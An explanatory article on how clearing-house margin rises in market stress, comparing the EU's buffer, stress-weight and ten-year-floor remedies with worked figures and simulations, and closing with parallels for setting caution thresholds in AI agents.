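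The share of surveyed clients who found margin calls highly predictable fell from 59% in February to 40% in March, and more clients sold assets to pay the calls. Daily variation margin peaked at $140 billion, compared with about $25 billion in February. Clearing houses mostly passed those payments from participants with losses to participants with gains, but they kept the initial margin they collected.

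Even so, 55% of clients reported no increased need for cash from their cleared derivatives. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO also state that margin was not the sole or main cause of the rush for cash in March 2020. Central banks lent and bought assets on a huge scale, which helped clients avoid selling at distressed prices. We therefore can't tell from that month how far the spiral of margin calls and sales would have gone without the central banks' help.

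Trades that bypass clearing houses allow a rough comparison between reactive and steady margins. Most banks calculate the required initial margin on these trades with a shared standard model designed to react slowly to volatility. The collateral they posted to meet this requirement averaged $47.5 billion a day in February and $50.7 billion in March, a rise of only 7%.

A steadier setting can avoid most of the jump, but it costs more, because margin on these trades is generally higher than on cleared ones. A stable requirement may also be too low, and no wave of defaults tested whether these deposits were large enough.

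### Three European remedies

European law requires every clearing house to use at least one of three tools against procyclicality:

- *A buffer.* The clearing house adds at least 25% to the calculated margin and may temporarily use up this extra amount when margins are rising significantly.
- *A stress weight.* It gives at least 25% of the weight in its calculation to observations from periods of market stress.
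- *A floor.* It never charges less than the margin that ten years of volatility would imply.

The table applies each tool to the earlier example. Volatility is 1% in calm markets, 2% in unsettled ones and 4% in stress, and averages 1.8% over ten years. The stress weight combines 75% of the current margin with 25% of the stress margin, weights that Murphy and colleagues also used. The figures assume that the formula has fully adjusted to each new level of volatility, and that the clearing house has released the whole buffer by the time volatility reaches 2%.

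| Tool | Calm | Unsettled | Stress | Stress margin divided by calm margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% | 4.0 |
| 25% buffer | 2.9% | 4.7% | 9.3% | 3.2 |
| 25% stress weight | 4.1% | 5.8% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Ten-year floor | 4.2% | 4.7% | 9.3% | 2.2 |

Every dollar of extra margin in calm markets reduces the later increase by a dollar. The buffer looks weakest here mainly because it is the smallest, and a buffer of 80% would match the floor. On a $100 million position, the floor requires an extra $1.9 million in calm markets. A participant who borrows that money at 3% pays about $56,000 a year in interest.

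The floor removes most of the first increase, from calm to unsettled markets, but none of the second. The stress weight reduces each increase by a quarter.

None of the three tools keeps the risk near its intended level on the first day of a shock. The deposit is meant to leave a 1% chance that the next day's loss exceeds it. If volatility jumps from 1% to 4% overnight, that chance is 28% without any tool, 23% with the buffer and 15% with either of the others.

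### How each remedy can fail

How well the buffer works depends on when the clearing house releases it. A clearing house that never released it would always charge 1.25 times the calculated margin, so its margin calls would be 25% larger than with no buffer. Murphy and colleagues describe a simple release rule, in which the clearing house charges the extra 25% until margin reaches a ceiling, then holds it there until the calculated margin exceeds the ceiling. In the example, a ceiling of 4.65% would keep margin constant while volatility rose from 1.6% to 2%, but the buffer would then be used up with most of the shock still to come.

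Something similar happened in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted energy markets. ESMA found that some margin increases were far too large for a 25% buffer to absorb. Prices and volatility rose together, which is especially hard on participants whose margin is a percentage of the price. If a contract's price doubles from €100 to €200 while its volatility doubles from 1% to 2%, its margin rises from €2.30 to €9.30. Commodity traders and other non-financial firms were under the most pressure because they often can't raise cash quickly.

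The stress weight works only if the record includes a severe enough period. In the example, if volatility reached 8%, twice the level of the reference period, the correct margin would be 18.6%, but the weighted formula would give 16.3%. The stress weight would then reduce margin in the worst market conditions on record.

The ten-year floor is also measured from past volatility, but it changes slowly. A ten-year volatility of 1.8% implies that about 15% of days were stressful. If only 5% had been, the volatility would be 1.3%, and the floor would fall from 4.2% to 3.1%. After ten calm years, the floor would offer no protection. A crisis also drops out of the window once it is more than ten years old, as the 2008 financial crisis had by March 2020.

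### Comparing the remedies in simulation

Murphy and colleagues tested the tools on a simulated portfolio of interest-rate, currency and credit derivatives, designed to resemble the positions between two large dealers. They generated 1,000 market histories of 12 years each, using the first ten years of each history to set the tools and the last two to test them. The true risk is known in a simulation, so they could measure how far each margin was above or below the right level. They measured procyclicality as the average 30-day increase in margin among the largest tenth of changes.

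A 25% buffer with its ceiling at the 70th percentile of past margins reduced that average by 24 percentage points without dramatically raising excess margin. When the ceiling was higher than any margin in the previous ten years, the buffer was hardly ever used, so participants paid more even though margin was as procyclical as it was without the tool.

The researchers set their floors at percentiles of past margins, which is more flexible than the European rule. Even a low floor, at the 10th percentile, cut the largest increases by almost 10 points. Higher floors cut them further but required more unnecessary margin in calm markets. The stress weight also reduced procyclicality, but it left margins too low when the chosen reference period was too mild.

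The proposed fix for that weakness is a weight that changes with current volatility. It approaches 50% in very calm markets, equals 25% when volatility matches that of the reference period, and falls further as volatility rises above that level. In the example, this raises the margin in calm markets to 5.3%, more than twice the unadjusted amount. At a volatility of 8%, it gives a margin of 17.4%, closer to the required 18.6% than the fixed weight's 16.3%. In the simulations, the changing weight reduced both procyclicality and margin shortfalls.

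They also tried limiting daily increases in margin. A loose limit smoothed margin with little downside, but the tightest one made shortfalls about 10% larger. ESMA rejected such limits out of a similar concern that they could stop a clearing house from responding to real danger and leave it with too little collateral.

No tool was best for every purpose, because the choice depends on how a regulator weighs sudden margin increases against unnecessary margin in calm times. The ranking might also change with another portfolio, or with a model fitted to years other than 2009–2014. Murphy and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators could eventually prescribe results instead of tools. For example, regulators might require the highest margin on a clearing house's riskiest portfolios to stay below three times the lowest. In the worked example, the stress weight and the floor would meet that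 limit, but the buffer would not.

They also suggest that margin should rise by no more than half within 30 days. If the whole shock occurred within that time, margin in calm conditions would have to be 6.2%, which is 2.7 times what those conditions require. None of the three tools, at its legal minimum, produces a calm margin near that level.

### The rules since 2023

In July 2023, ESMA proposed changes to all three tools. Clearing houses would have to justify the size of their buffer, which would still have to be at least 25%. Margin calculated with the stress weight could not be lower than margin calculated without it, which would prevent the failure at a volatility of 8%. The ten-year record used to calculate the floor would have to include periods of extreme movements, from earlier decades if necessary.

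The proposal would also have required each clearing house to explain why its chosen tool suits its products, its members and its way of managing risk. ESMA had looked for a single best rule for releasing the buffer and found none that worked for all products and crises. It therefore wanted clearing houses to set thresholds in advance but to be free to depart from them if following them would make matters worse.

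It is unclear whether the European Commission adopted these changes, and the three original options appear to remain in force. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA consults on guarantees as CCP collateral* (2026) describes a further proposal to amend the same regulation, but that proposal concerns collateral and investments, not procyclicality.

Other recent work aims mainly to make margin calls easier to predict and meet. The international bodies behind the 2022 review have since published further reports on margin, announced in IOSCO's *Global standard-setting bodies publish three Final Reports on margin* (2025). In March 2026, ESMA completed draft standards on what clearing houses must tell participants about the tools for simulating their margin, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA final draft RTS on margin transparency requirements and clearing costs* (2026). ESMA's *Final Report RTS Admission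 Criteria Elements* (2026) contains draft standards on how clearing houses should assess whether non-financial members can meet margin requirements. These measures don't change the size of a jump in margin, but a firm that can predict the jump can set cash aside for it.

### What carries over to a single agent

An agent that sets its caution from recent experience has the same problem at the start of a shock. If a mailbox agent lowers its deletion threshold after each quiet month, the threshold will be at its lowest when an audit begins. A longer record of quiet months does not protect against such drift, so the agent, like a robust planner, needs a separate allowance for it.

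A floor helps if it is based on bad periods rather than a long average. An agent in a new office may have no bad period on record. Clearing houses have the same problem with new products, and ESMA suggested that they consider hypothetical crises as well as historical ones. A developer could similarly use the worst months of other offices, or a hypothetical audit, to set a minimum level of caution that quiet months cannot lower.

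The feedback between margin calls and prices mostly doesn't apply to agents. A mailbox agent that becomes more careful doesn't make the office's mail more dangerous. Clearing houses release buffers, and some people favour limits on how fast margins can rise, to spare participants a sudden demand for cash. A single agent usually has no such reason to delay an increase in caution, so it would be better to let its caution rise at once and limit how quickly it can fall.

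The exception is a large group of agents that react to the same signal and depend on the same resource. Trading agents that all cut their positions when volatility rises could push prices down together, as margin calls can. If 200 office agents all began escalating more often on the same morning, they could send the finance office more questions than it could answer carefully. Their owner might then prefer to have them escalate somewhat more all year, with enough reviewers to handle the questions, for the same reason that a clearing house collects extra margin in calm markets.
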